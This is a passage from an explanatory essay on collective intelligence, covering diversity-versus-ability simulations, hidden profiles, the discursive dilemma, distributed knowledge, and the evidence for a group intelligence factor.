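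Repeated guesses by one person are an extreme case. In a 2018 study of three estimation competitions run by a Dutch casino, Van Dolder and Van den Assem reported that averaging many guesses by one person was barely better than averaging two guesses by different people. By the formula, this would happen if a person's successive errors had a correlation of slightly less than a half.

### Searching in different ways

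Votes and averages combine finished answers, but members can also help each other while they are still searching. A widely cited argument about this kind of help is that variety matters more than ability. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated solvers searching a ring of 2,000 possible solutions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had a list of three numbers that set how far ahead it looked. A solver with the list 1, 4, 11 checked one place ahead, then four, then eleven. It moved whenever it found a higher value and stopped when none of the three checks found one. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, and the group stopped when no member could find a higher value.

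Hong and Page ranked every possible solver by its average result. They then compared a group of the best solvers with a randomly chosen group 50 times for each setting.

| Setting | Group of the best | Random group |
|---|---|---|
| Ten solvers, looking up to 12 places ahead | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Twenty solvers, looking up to 12 places ahead | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Ten solvers, looking up to 20 places ahead | 93.52 | 96.08 |

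In one typical run, the best single solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. Individual ability therefore varied little, and both groups did much better than any of their members. Hong and Page's explanation was that the best solvers used similar methods and got stuck in the same places.

They also proved a theorem. It has four main conditions:

- Solvers never finish with a worse solution than the one they started from.
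- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- At every solution except the best, some solver in the population can find an improvement.
- One solver has a better average result than all the others.

The group also gets stuck only where all its members are stuck. Under these conditions, with probability one, there are group sizes for which solvers drawn at random outperform an equal number of the best solvers from a larger random draw. For every solution short of the best, a large enough random group will include someone who can improve on it. The best solvers from a very large draw will all be copies of the single best solver, which sometimes fails.

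In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found an error in the proof. Hong and Page's formal condition requires only that some solver can move from any solution short of the best, but the move need not be an improvement. In her counterexample, two solutions have equal value and the solvers keep moving between them without reaching the best one. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value, but she argued that it is then trivial. With six kinds of solver, fifty random draws will very probably include all six, while the best fifty out of 10,000 draws will very probably be fifty copies of the best one. The random group then has six methods and the other group has one, so the random group's advantage is hardly surprising. Hiring people is different because an employer cannot hire fifty copies of an applicant, and fifty people, unlike fifty copies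 of a program, could divide up the work.

Thompson also reproduced the simulation and got the same result, but she disputed the explanation. The simulation generally breaks the theorem's third condition, because all the solvers are likely to get stuck at some good solution when none of them can find a better one. When she assembled groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the experiment showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades.

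Hong and Page had already acknowledged in 2004 that identical top solvers were an artefact of the simplified theorem, and that in their general version the best solvers became similar but not identical. Daniel Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), called Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but valued her point about randomness. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends the original explanation and argues that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. The simulation gives some support for this, because Hong and Page's measure counts the lists 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different, although both solvers take the same steps in the same repeating order. A group can therefore have the highest possible diversity score without searching in very different ways.

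That reply weakens Thompson's evidence about the cause, but it does not show that diversity trumps ability. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication of Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models cannot reliably show whether or when it does. Evidence from people is also mixed. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, Krause and colleagues confirmed the prediction when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem.

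The dispute does not affect the more modest claim that a group may solve a problem that its nominal group would not, because one member can continue where another is stuck, as in Lorge and Solomon's model of puzzles with several stages. Page, in *Making the Difference*, calls this kind of gain superadditivity because it comes from combining people's tools rather than spreading risk across them. But working in sequence is not always best. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared chains of people who built on their predecessors' solutions with people who worked separately and had the best solution selected afterwards. The better method depended on the complexity of the problem and on an aspect of individual skill.

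### Dividing work and knowledge

Members can also differ because they have specialised. Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a workshop where ten men divided the steps of pin-making among themselves and produced about 48,000 pins a day. He thought an untrained man working alone could not have made twenty. Specialisation increased output per hour of labour without any of the men needing an unusual idea, so the workshop would have passed the test of equal effort.

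Leonard Read's essay *I, Pencil* (1958) argues that no single person knows how to make a pencil. Loggers cut the cedar, miners dig the graphite, and other people make the lacquer, the brass and the eraser, as well as the saws, ships and machines they all use. AI Impacts treats the pencil as an example of specialisation, in which each process requires skills that take a long time to learn. One person might learn many of these skills given enough years, so although the essay establishes that nobody has all this knowledge, it leaves open whether anybody could.

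The economist Friedrich Hayek explained how people can use knowledge that nobody has gathered in one place. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local, such as which machine is standing idle or which supplier is reliable, and that no planner could collect it in time. In his example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users all over the world economise, though hardly any of them need to know what happened.

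Prices work here because users can get most of what they need for their own decisions from a single number. They fail when that number leaves out something important, such as the harm from pollution that no one pays for. They are also a poor substitute for design. A commenter on the AI Impacts article points out that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on getting an asset market to design a nuclear plant directly. A firm that designs one has to divide the work so that the parts fit together, and then check that they do, as Boeing's teams did with the 777.

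Carletti, Guarino and colleagues (2020), in *Problem Solving*, describe the ideal case with a simple model. Each person has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1 on every topic, and a task's difficulty is the minimum level it requires on all of them. The group's level on each topic is that of its most knowledgeable member. Suppose a task with three topics has difficulty 0.6. One person has levels 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and another has 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. Neither has the required level on all three topics, but as a group they have 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, so they succeed.

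In a model by Carletti and colleagues, a group's advantage over its average member shrank on easy tasks as members became more knowledgeable, because they could increasingly manage alone. On hard tasks the advantage grew, because a group whose members know little is likely to lack some of the knowledge the task requires. But the model assumes that whatever one member knows is immediately available to everyone.

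### Information that stays hidden

Real groups often don't meet that assumption. Suppose three people are choosing between two candidates. Ann has six strengths, but each person knows of a different two. Bob has three strengths, and everyone knows all of them. Each person sees two strengths in Ann and three in Bob, so all three would vote for Bob. Yet the group's distributed knowledge, meaning what follows from everything the members know taken together, favours Ann. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

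Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups pool what their members know in a 1985 experiment. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. In some groups, everyone read all the information. In others, each member read only part of it, so that the best candidate looked unimpressive, although the four together had all the information. More than four-fifths of the fully informed groups chose the best candidate, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others. Discussion could have corrected the members' first impressions in those groups, but it mostly didn't.

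Part of the reason is probability. If each member who knows a fact has a 0.3 chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76, compared with 0.3 for a fact known to only one. This is the nominal-group formula again, but here the effect hurts the group, because members mostly discuss what everybody already knew. People also tend to argue for the option they preferred at the start, and may give little weight to new facts that count against it.

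The finding has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. This shows that knowledge can be present in a group and have no effect on what the group does. It does not show how often ordinary committees go wrong, because the experimenters arranged the information so that what everyone knew pointed to the wrong choice. In many real decisions, the shared facts and the private facts point the same way.

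### Finding an answer and recognising one

Most of these mechanisms require members to accept the right contribution when somebody offers it. The solvers in Hong and Page's model always knew which of two solutions was better, but people often do not. A group's gain therefore depends on how much easier it is to recognise a right answer than to find one.

Factorising a number is a clear case of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,051 may take a while, but anyone can check 83 × 97 with a single multiplication. Only one member has to find the answer, and the others can confirm it even if they couldn't have found it themselves. Choosing between two long-term business strategies is at the opposite extreme. The member who proposes the right one may be unable to prove it, and the group may prefer a more confident colleague's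 proposal.

In the earlier example, four people each have a 0.3 chance of finding the answer. If the group always recognises the answer when someone finds it, it succeeds 76 per cent of the time, the same rate as their nominal group. If it recognises the answer only half the time, it succeeds 38 per cent of the time. If it picks one of the four proposals at random, it succeeds 30 per cent of the time, no better than its average member.

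More proposals do not make up for poor checking. Imagine a hard problem on which only 1 per cent of proposals are right, and a group that keeps considering proposals until one passes its check. The check always passes a right answer but passes a wrong one with probability *f*. The accepted answer is then right with probability

0.01/(0.01 + 0.99*f*).

The accepted answer is right only 17 per cent of the time if the check lets through one wrong answer in twenty, and 91 per cent of the time if it lets through one in a thousand. Adding people would help the group accept an answer sooner but would not change either percentage. On hard problems, where wrong proposals greatly outnumber right ones, a group can benefit from its size only if its check is very strict.

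Consistent with this, *The more the merrier?* concludes that large groups might not be preferable on complex problems whose right answers are hard to demonstrate. Shaw observed that group members rejected each other's errors more often than their own. This suggests that groups may have an advantage in checking, but only where members can tell an error from an unfamiliar idea.

### What each mechanism can achieve

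Groups usually rely on several mechanisms at once. A firm may divide a design among specialists, let them improve each other's drafts, and put the final choice to a vote. The weakest step limits the result, so a committee that votes down the best draft loses whatever the specialists gained. The table gives the highest standard each mechanism can reach when its condition holds, which is often well above the standard it guarantees.

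| Mechanism | Required condition | Type of task | Highest standard it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Members are right more often than wrong, are of similar ability, and make different mistakes | Choosing between given answers | Best member; it can match the nominal group but never beat it |
| Averaging | Some guesses are too high and others too low, and errors are not strongly correlated | Estimating a quantity | An estimate closer than any member's; only an advantage over the average member is guaranteed |
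| Varied search | Members get stuck in different places and can tell when a solution has improved | Improving a solution step by step | A problem no member solved |
| Division of labour | The work splits into parts, and someone makes sure they fit together | Large projects that need many skills | A problem no member solved, sometimes with less labour than one person would need |
| Pooling dispersed information | Members share and use what only they know, or a signal such as a price conveys it | Decisions that depend on many separate facts | A problem no member solved |
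| Recognising a right answer | Checking is easier than finding, and the check rejects nearly all wrong answers | Puzzles, proofs and designs that people can test | Nominal group |

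## Deciding whether an ability belongs to the group or to its members

People who say that a group is more than its members often treat two claims as one. The first is that the group can do something none of its members can do alone. The second is that nobody could explain this ability by describing the members and how they work together. Adam Smith's pin-makers show that the first can be true without the second. Together they made far more pins than they could have made separately, and knowing which man did which step fully explains how.

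### Weak and strong emergence

A property is emergent if a whole has it and its parts do not. In *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished two senses of the word. A weakly emergent property is surprising, but someone who knew everything about the parts and their interactions could derive it in principle. A strongly emergent property arises from the parts, but nobody could derive it from facts about them, even in principle.

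A traffic jam is weakly emergent. It can travel backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, and a simulation containing only cars, drivers' reactions and a road will reproduce it. Chalmers thought consciousness was the only clear case of strong emergence, and many philosophers think there are none.

The facts about the parts have to include how the parts work together. Someone who knew only how many pins each man could make alone would badly underestimate the workshop's output, but this isn't a sign of strong emergence, because the error comes only from not knowing about the division of labour.

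A group can outperform its members in an entirely predictable way, so the claim that it does requires neither weak nor strong emergence. Weak emergence matters for a different warning, that testing people or machines one at a time may not reveal how they will behave together. Strong emergence is necessary only for the claim that a group's ability would remain unexplained after a full account of its members, rules and tools. The comparison between organisations and advanced AI depends on what organisations can do, so it does not need strong emergence.

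A full account may still be very hard to give. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*, summarise a discussion about how far one can break a collective computation down into the work of intermediate parts. Digital computers divide neatly into modules, but groups of animals or neurons may well not. If we fail to find such parts in a group, that is evidence that the group is complicated, but an explanation may still be possible.

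### Three judges and two premises

The best-known recent argument that groups have judgements of their own starts from a puzzle about courts that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses Kornhauser and Sager's example, in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

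| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. But a majority thinks there was a contract, a majority thinks the defendant broke it, and a majority thinks he is not liable. If the court adopts the majority's view on every question, it contradicts itself. This happens because the majority that finds a contract and the majority that finds a breach have only judge 3 in common.

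The court can avoid the contradiction by voting on the two premises and drawing the conclusion from them, in which case the defendant loses, or by voting only on liability, in which case he wins. List and Pettit call this choice the discursive dilemma, because a group cannot always follow its members' views on each question and stay consistent.

In a more extreme conflict, a group can adopt a policy that none of its members supports. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition and therefore opposes the sacrifice. But each condition has the support of the other two workers, so if they vote on the conditions separately, they approve the sacrifice.

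A group can also face the dilemma without voting on premises and a conclusion together. List and Pettit describe a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, its earlier decisions limit how it can consistently vote.

### The impossibility result

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They considered any procedure that takes the members' judgements on a set of connected propositions and produces judgements for the group. The set includes at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q". There are at least two members, and each member's judgements are

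- complete: for every proposition, the member accepts either it or its negation;
- consistent: the member never accepts both;
- deductively closed: the member accepts every proposition in the set that follows from the others he or she accepts.

The theorem is that no procedure can guarantee group judgements with these same three properties while also meeting three conditions:

- Universal domain. The procedure works for every possible combination of judgements by such members.
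- Anonymity. It makes no difference which member holds which set of judgements.
- Systematicity. The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on what the members think about that proposition, and depends on it in the same way for every proposition.

The court example shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that propositions with the same number of supporters must get the same verdict. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q "the defendant broke it". Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the denial of "P and Q", so the court must accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, a proposition it has not accepted.

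A similar split is possible for any larger odd number of members. With an even number, half the members can accept "P and Q" while the other half deny it. The group must then accept both "P and Q" and its negation, or neither, so its judgements are either inconsistent or incomplete.

Groups avoid contradictions by giving up one of the requirements. If an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no, majority voting doesn't produce contradictions, because the majority always agrees with the member in the middle. Relying on such a lineup gives up universal domain. A board that lets its chair resolve contradictions gives up anonymity. A group that judges only when everyone agrees gives up completeness, and List and Pettit expect most such groups would get nothing done. A court that votes on the premises gives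 up systematicity, because it infers liability from those votes instead of counting votes on liability.

### What the group's judgement depends on

Suppose another court has one judge who answers yes to all three questions and two who answer no to all three. Its judges also split one to two on liability. But if both courts vote on the premises, the court in the table finds the defendant liable and the other court does not. We therefore can't work out what either court will decide from the judges' opinions about liability alone, but we can if we know their opinions on all three questions and the voting procedure.

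One thing supervenes on another if it cannot differ unless the other differs too. In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit (2005) hold that a rational group's judgements supervene on its members' whole sets of judgements, but not proposition by proposition. The group's judgement on one proposition can also depend on what members judge about others. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List compares this to some philosophers' view that mental states depend on the brain without being reducible to it. He applies the idea only to groups organised well enough to act on beliefs and goals, such as courts and companies. An opinion poll, by contrast, only summarises what individuals think.

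We have just derived each court's verdict from the judges' votes and the rule for combining them, so this is not strong emergence. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit themselves call the autonomy of groups "epistemological rather than ontological." But they add that people who think only about individuals have little chance of keeping track of what a group is disposed to do.

Critics doubt that this makes a group irreducible in any interesting sense. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that "irreducible" should mean more than "very hard to explain". They see no reason to call a group irreducible if someone with enough time and information could explain it through its members. They also argue that systematicity can fail because of the individuals involved. Their example is the body that writes international accounting standards, and they draw on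 interviews with 21 people who worked for it or dealt with it.

In 1995 this body's predecessor had three years to produce a set of core standards or lose the backing of the international organisation of stock-exchange regulators. Its board members spent very little time on the technical content of one standard and voted for a near copy of the American version without judging its parts. They did so because they feared that their organisation would otherwise become irrelevant. Later, some board members had more influence because they were forceful or were native English speakers, which violates anonymity. We can explain both cases by describing only individuals.

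One accounting body cannot show that every group is like this, and Alexander and Morley accept that irreducible group agents may be possible. They think that anyone who says such groups exist must now prove it. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) goes further and argues that List and Pettit's inference is invalid, because the fact that a group must often believe what few of its members believe does not prevent us from explaining the group through its members.

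Members may also defeat the procedure meant to keep the group consistent. Judge 1 thinks the defendant is not liable. If the court votes on the premises, judge 1 can get this result by pretending to doubt that there was a valid contract, because that premise then loses by two votes to one. The philosopher Lars Moen argues that we should expect such strategic voting, and that members' preferences then determine the group's attitudes. By contrast, Ross (2006), in *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality*, thinks there are empirical reasons to question whether a group's rationality depends even on its members' whole sets of judgements.

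The individualists have the better case that a group can, in principle, be explained in terms of its members. But List and Pettit are right that, in practice, anyone predicting a committee's decision should find out which procedure it uses and its members' views on the reasons, as well as their views on the conclusion.

### Knowledge that nobody has

The judges voted on the question before them, but a group can also have information that settles a question nobody has thought about. Suppose a nurse knows that a patient takes a certain medicine (p), and a pharmacist knows that if the patient takes it, the planned anaesthetic is dangerous (if p then q). In this minimal example of distributed knowledge, neither of them knows that the anaesthetic is dangerous (q), but it follows from what they know together.

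To define it formally, let *W*ᵢ be the set of situations that member *i*'s knowledge does not rule out. Member *i* knows a proposition if it is true in every situation in *W*ᵢ. A group of *n* members has distributed knowledge of a proposition if it is true in every situation in

*W*₁ ∩ *W*₂ ∩ … ∩ *W*ₙ,

which contains the situations that no member can rule out. In the example there are four situations to consider:

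| Situation | Nurse, who knows p | Pharmacist, who knows "if p then q" | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| p true, q true | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| p true, q false | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| p false, q true | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| p false, q false | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |

The nurse has two possible situations left, and the pharmacist has three. Neither can tell whether q is true, because each has at least one situation where it is true and one where it is false. When they pool their information, only one situation remains possible, and q is true in it.

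Distributed knowledge shows that a group can have something no member has. This isn't mysterious, since distributed knowledge is defined only in terms of what the members know. But the group has this knowledge only in a very weak sense. The nurse and the pharmacist may never speak to each other, in which case the patient still gets the dangerous anaesthetic.

The definition also ignores the time and effort that reasoning takes. Anyone who knows a set of axioms counts as knowing every theorem that follows from them, including theorems nobody will prove for centuries. Distributed knowledge is therefore an upper limit on what people could work out if they shared their information, which is a reason to be cautious about calling it understanding.

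### Navigating a ship

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how sailors on a US Navy helicopter carrier continually combined their information to track the ship's position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported their bearings by telephone. Another sailor wrote the bearings down, and a plotter drew each one as a line on a chart. The ship was where the lines crossed. Three lines rarely meet at exactly one point, so the plotter could judge roughly how large the error was from the size of the triangle between them.

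Hutchins treated the sailors and their instruments as a single system that computed the ship's position. The plotter could work without seeing the lighthouse, using a sighting from a sailor who didn't need to know where the ship was. Drawing lines on a chart replaced much of the trigonometry the team would otherwise have needed. Examining only what was in each sailor's head would miss much of how the team found the ship's position.

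Once, as the ship was entering harbour, an engineering failure disabled the gyrocompass. The team then had to calculate each bearing by adding several numbers, such as the ship's magnetic heading and corrections to it. After some confusion, the men settled into an efficient division of the arithmetic. Hutchins argued that nobody had planned this division. Each man had adjusted to what the others were giving him, so the team arrived at the division before any member recognised it as a solution.

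This is weak emergence, because no member designed the new arrangement but Hutchins explained it by following the calculations from one person to the next. His explanation would have been worse without the telephone, the chart or the order in which people spoke, which is a good reason to study the group as a unit. But that is no reason to think the group had powers beyond those of its members, their tools and the relations among them. We also can't tell from one team how often groups under pressure reorganise themselves so well.

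### Who knows the result

The plotter did know where the ship was, but only by trusting bearings that others had taken. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that much scientific knowledge is like this. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment alone, and some did not know how their colleagues had arrived at particular numbers. Unlike the nurse and the pharmacist, the physicists reached a conclusion and accepted it, though each of them lacked some of the evidence.

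If knowing a result requires having the evidence for it, none of the 99 authors knows their paper's result. Hardwig saw two ways to avoid concluding that nobody knows it. Perhaps a person can know something on evidence that only other people have, or perhaps the group knows it. He suggested that the second option might be easier to accept, because it keeps the traditional idea that a knower understands the claim and has the evidence for it.

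Others hold that only individuals know things. Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, wrote in 1975 that ascribing mental states to a group is always an indirect way of ascribing them to its members. The philosopher of science Ronald Giere accepted that navigation and experiments can involve distributed cognition, but argued in 2007 that this does not require a distributed knower. On his view, people and instruments produce a result together, but only people know it.

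Individualists can add that people ordinarily know things on trust, such as their own dates of birth, which they learn from others. A drawback of this view is that it allows a physicist to know a result that only a colleague in another laboratory could defend.

Jennifer Lackey takes a position between these views in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021). She holds that a group believes something only if a significant share of its operative members, meaning those with the relevant authority, believe it for reasons that fit together. One of her arguments concerns a tobacco company whose directors agree to treat smoking as harmless although none of them believes it. If their agreement made this the company's belief, the company would not be lying when it told the public that smoking is harmless. Lackey's account avoids that result. It also implies that Pettit's three workers, whose votes commit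 them to a sacrifice none of them supports, do not believe as a group that they should make it.

For Lackey, the number of believers is not enough to justify a group's belief, which must also be able to survive full disclosure of the members' evidence and rational discussion of it. In the earlier example of a hidden profile, each of three people had good reason to prefer Bob, but their combined evidence favoured Ann. On Lackey's account, the group is not justified in thinking that Bob is better, even though each member may be. She also denies that a group can know something that none of its members knows, partly because a group cannot act on information that no member has taken in. On this view, the nurse and the pharmacist do not know, even together, that the anaesthetic is dangerous.

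Hardwig, Giere and Lackey could agree on every detail of how the sailors and physicists got their results and still disagree about who knows those results. So saying that "the group knows" is not evidence that the group has an extra ability. It is more useful to ask which members could use the information, and whether anyone could assemble the evidence if someone challenged the result.

### Measuring how far a group is more than its parts

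Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, tried to replace such arguments with a measurement. They borrowed a quantity called integrated information, or Φ (phi), which neuroscientists had proposed as a measure of consciousness. The version they used for small groups is

Φ = *I*(*X*ₚ; *X*) − *I*(*A*ₚ; *A*) − *I*(*B*ₚ; *B*).

Here *X* is the present state of the whole group, and *X*ₚ is its state a short time earlier. *A* and *B* are the two parts of the group, split so that they depend on each other as little as possible. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one state reduces uncertainty about another. Φ is high when the group's past predicts its present much better than each part's past predicts that part's present.

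Suppose two people each hold up a red or green card at every step, choosing their first card at random. If both keep repeating their own card, the pair's past gives two bits of information about its present, and each person's past gives one bit about that person's own present, so Φ is 2 − 1 − 1, or 0. If each person instead copies the card the other has just shown, the pair's past still gives two bits, but each person's past gives none about their own present, so Φ is 2 − 0 − 0, or 2.

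Engel and Malone applied the measure to 68 groups of four who had worked on tasks such as brainstorming, remembering details of videos and solving puzzles from an intelligence test. Some groups talked face to face and the others used text chat. The measure used only who was talking or typing at each moment, not what they said. For the groups that talked, software divided the audio from each person's microphone into steps of a fifth of a second. Engel and Malone used a delay of two seconds for these groups because it gave the highest average Φ.

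Groups with a higher Φ tended to score higher overall on the tasks. The correlation was 0.37, so Φ statistically accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in scores. Without one borderline outlier, the correlation falls to 0.29 and the share to about 8 per cent. In a separate analysis of 999 Wikipedia articles, groups of editors who produced better articles also tended to have a higher Φ.

These correlations suggest that successful groups interact more interdependently, and the correlations may help predict which groups will do well. They do not show that interdependence causes success, since capable or motivated people might both respond to each other more and solve more problems. Engel and Malone also acknowledge that a simpler measure might predict performance just as well.

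No value of Φ could show that a group's ability is inexplicable, because researchers calculate Φ from the members' behaviour and the connections between them, which are exactly what an individualist would use to explain the group. For example, the two people who copy each other's cards have the highest Φ possible for such a pair, yet one sentence is enough to explain everything they do.

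## Testing whether groups have a general intelligence

Most of the experiments described so far tested groups on one kind of task. Intelligence, as defined at the start, means doing well on many kinds, so we need to know whether a group that does well on one task tends to do well on others. Many researchers doubted this because they thought a group good at producing intelligence reports, for example, might be poor at solving equations. Since 2010, psychologists have tested this with the statistical method they use to measure intelligence in individuals.

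### How test scores produce a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers found the same pattern across a wide range of mental tests. They could have found the opposite, since people who practise one skill may neglect another.

Factor analysis turns this pattern into a score. Researchers give many people the same tests and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. They then find the weighted average of the scores that best captures the differences between people, called the first factor. A test's correlation with this factor is its loading, and the average of the squared loadings is the share of variance the factor explains. For individuals, the first factor is *g*, or general intelligence. It usually explains 30 to 50 per cent of the variance, and later factors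 explain much less.

Whether such a share is impressive depends on the number of tests. Suppose there are *k* tests, each scaled to have a variance of 1, and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*. The first factor then gives all the tests equal weight and explains

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*

of the total variance. With five tests and a correlation of 0.28, this is 2.12/5, or 42 per cent. If the tests are unrelated it is still 20 per cent, because each test contributes a fifth of the variance. In a small sample, chance correlations push the figure higher.

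A large first factor may also not be general. If two tests have a correlation of −0.5, the first factor explains 75 per cent of the variance, but it separates people who are good at one test from people who are good at the other. A factor is general only if all the tests load on it in the same direction.

Even then, the factor summarises correlations without explaining them. People may do well on many tests because of one property of their brains or because the tests draw on overlapping skills.

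### The experiments of 2010

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) applied this method to 699 people working in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours together. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text. Each group then played draughts against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people, a wider range of tasks, and a final task in which groups designed a house with limited materials and strict building rules.

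In the first study, the average correlation between tasks was 0.28. The first factor explained 43 per cent of the variance and the second explained 18 per cent. In the second study, they explained 44 and 20 per cent. The researchers calculated that, with five tasks, a factor had to explain about 28 per cent of the variance to be worth keeping. In each study, only the first factor met this threshold, and they called it *c*, for collective intelligence.

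The *c* factor was much more closely related to some tasks than to others. These are the figures from the first study:

| Task | Correlation with *c* | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 0.86 | 74% |
| Typing | 0.80 | 64% |
| Shopping trip | 0.66 | 44% |
| Moral judgements | 0.42 | 18% |
| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 14% |
| Average | | 43% |

Part of each correlation is automatic, because a group's score on the task is used to calculate its *c* score. The final tasks are a better test because their scores are not used in that calculation. The correlation between *c* and success at draughts was 0.52, and *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) gives 0.28 for the house design. So *c* accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in success at draughts and 8 per cent for the house design.

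Members' intelligence was a poor predictor by comparison. Their average score on an intelligence test correlated at 0.18 with performance on the final task in both studies, which is too low to rule out chance. Across the two studies, *c* correlated at 0.15 with members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with the intelligence of the most intelligent member. Woolley and her colleagues also gave the design task to 63 people working alone, whose intelligence correlated at 0.33 with their performance. With samples of this size, the difference between 0.33 and 0.18 could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that intelligence matters less when people work together.

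Two other characteristics, social sensitivity and turn-taking, were more closely related to *c*. The researchers measured social sensitivity by showing people photographs of eyes and asking what the person pictured was thinking or feeling. The correlation between a group's average score on this test and *c* was 0.26. Groups in which a few people dominated the conversation did worse. The correlation between *c* and the unevenness of speaking turns was −0.41, though only some of the groups wore the badges that recorded who spoke. Groups with more women did better, largely because women scored higher on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

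The researchers measured these characteristics but did not change them, so their results don't show that a manager could raise a team's *c* by making everyone speak equally often.

### Better than other groups, not better than its members

A *c* factor shows that some groups are consistently better than others. It does not show that any group beats its best member.

Suppose three groups score 40, 50 and 60 on one task and 45, 55 and 65 on another, and the best member of each group would have scored 80 on both tasks alone. The groups' scores on the two tasks correlate perfectly, which is evidence for a *c* factor as strong as two tasks can provide, yet every group scored lower than its best member would have alone. Subtracting ten points from every group's score would not change the correlation, so factor analysis cannot detect a process loss that lowers all groups' scores equally.

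Conversely, every group could beat its best member on every task without there being a *c* factor, if the groups that did best on one task did not tend to do best on the others. To look for strong synergy, researchers must have each member do the same tasks alone. A *c* factor is also compatible with the finding in *The Task Space* that groups beat the best individual on some tasks and fall far behind on others.

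The *c* factor is at most evidence that a team that succeeds at one kind of work is more likely to succeed at another, so it does not support the claim that a company is more intelligent than its most intelligent employee.

### Groups that communicate only by text

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce even this more limited result. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis describe their attempt in LSE Business Review's *'Collective intelligence' is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017). They gave four tasks to 91 people working alone and found a general factor that correlated at 0.32 with a well-known intelligence test. They then gave the same tasks to 86 groups of three to five people who could communicate only by text chat. The average correlation between tasks was −0.05, and they found no general factor. Barlow and Dennis concluded that *c* is an ability to work well face to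 face, not a general intelligence.

Rowe and colleagues report that the first factor in this experiment explained 42 per cent of the variance, almost the same as in the 2010 studies. But only half of the correlations between tasks were positive, so this factor separates groups with different strengths rather than measuring a general ability.

An earlier experiment casts doubt on Barlow and Dennis's explanation. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 68 groups of four either to talk around a table or to use text chat without knowing who else was in their group. The first factor explained 49 per cent of the variance in the face-to-face groups and 41 per cent in the online groups. Average scores on the eyes test correlated with *c* at 0.53 face to face and 0.55 online, although the online members never saw each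 other.

Text chat alone therefore does not remove the *c* factor. The tasks may explain more of the disagreement. Engel and colleagues used a broad set that included reasoning puzzles, memory, typing and searching for patterns. Barlow and Dennis used brainstorming, choosing applicants for a college, planning a shopping trip and running an imaginary sweet factory. Rowe and colleagues point out that little evidence shows these tasks measure ability reliably. But the tasks did produce a general factor in individuals, so unreliability probably isn't the whole explanation. Some of the tasks may depend on different skills when people have to agree on an answer.

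### Whether *c* is just the members' intelligence

Groups could have a general factor simply because individuals do. If every group handed in the answers of its most intelligent member, a group with a very intelligent member would do well on most tasks.

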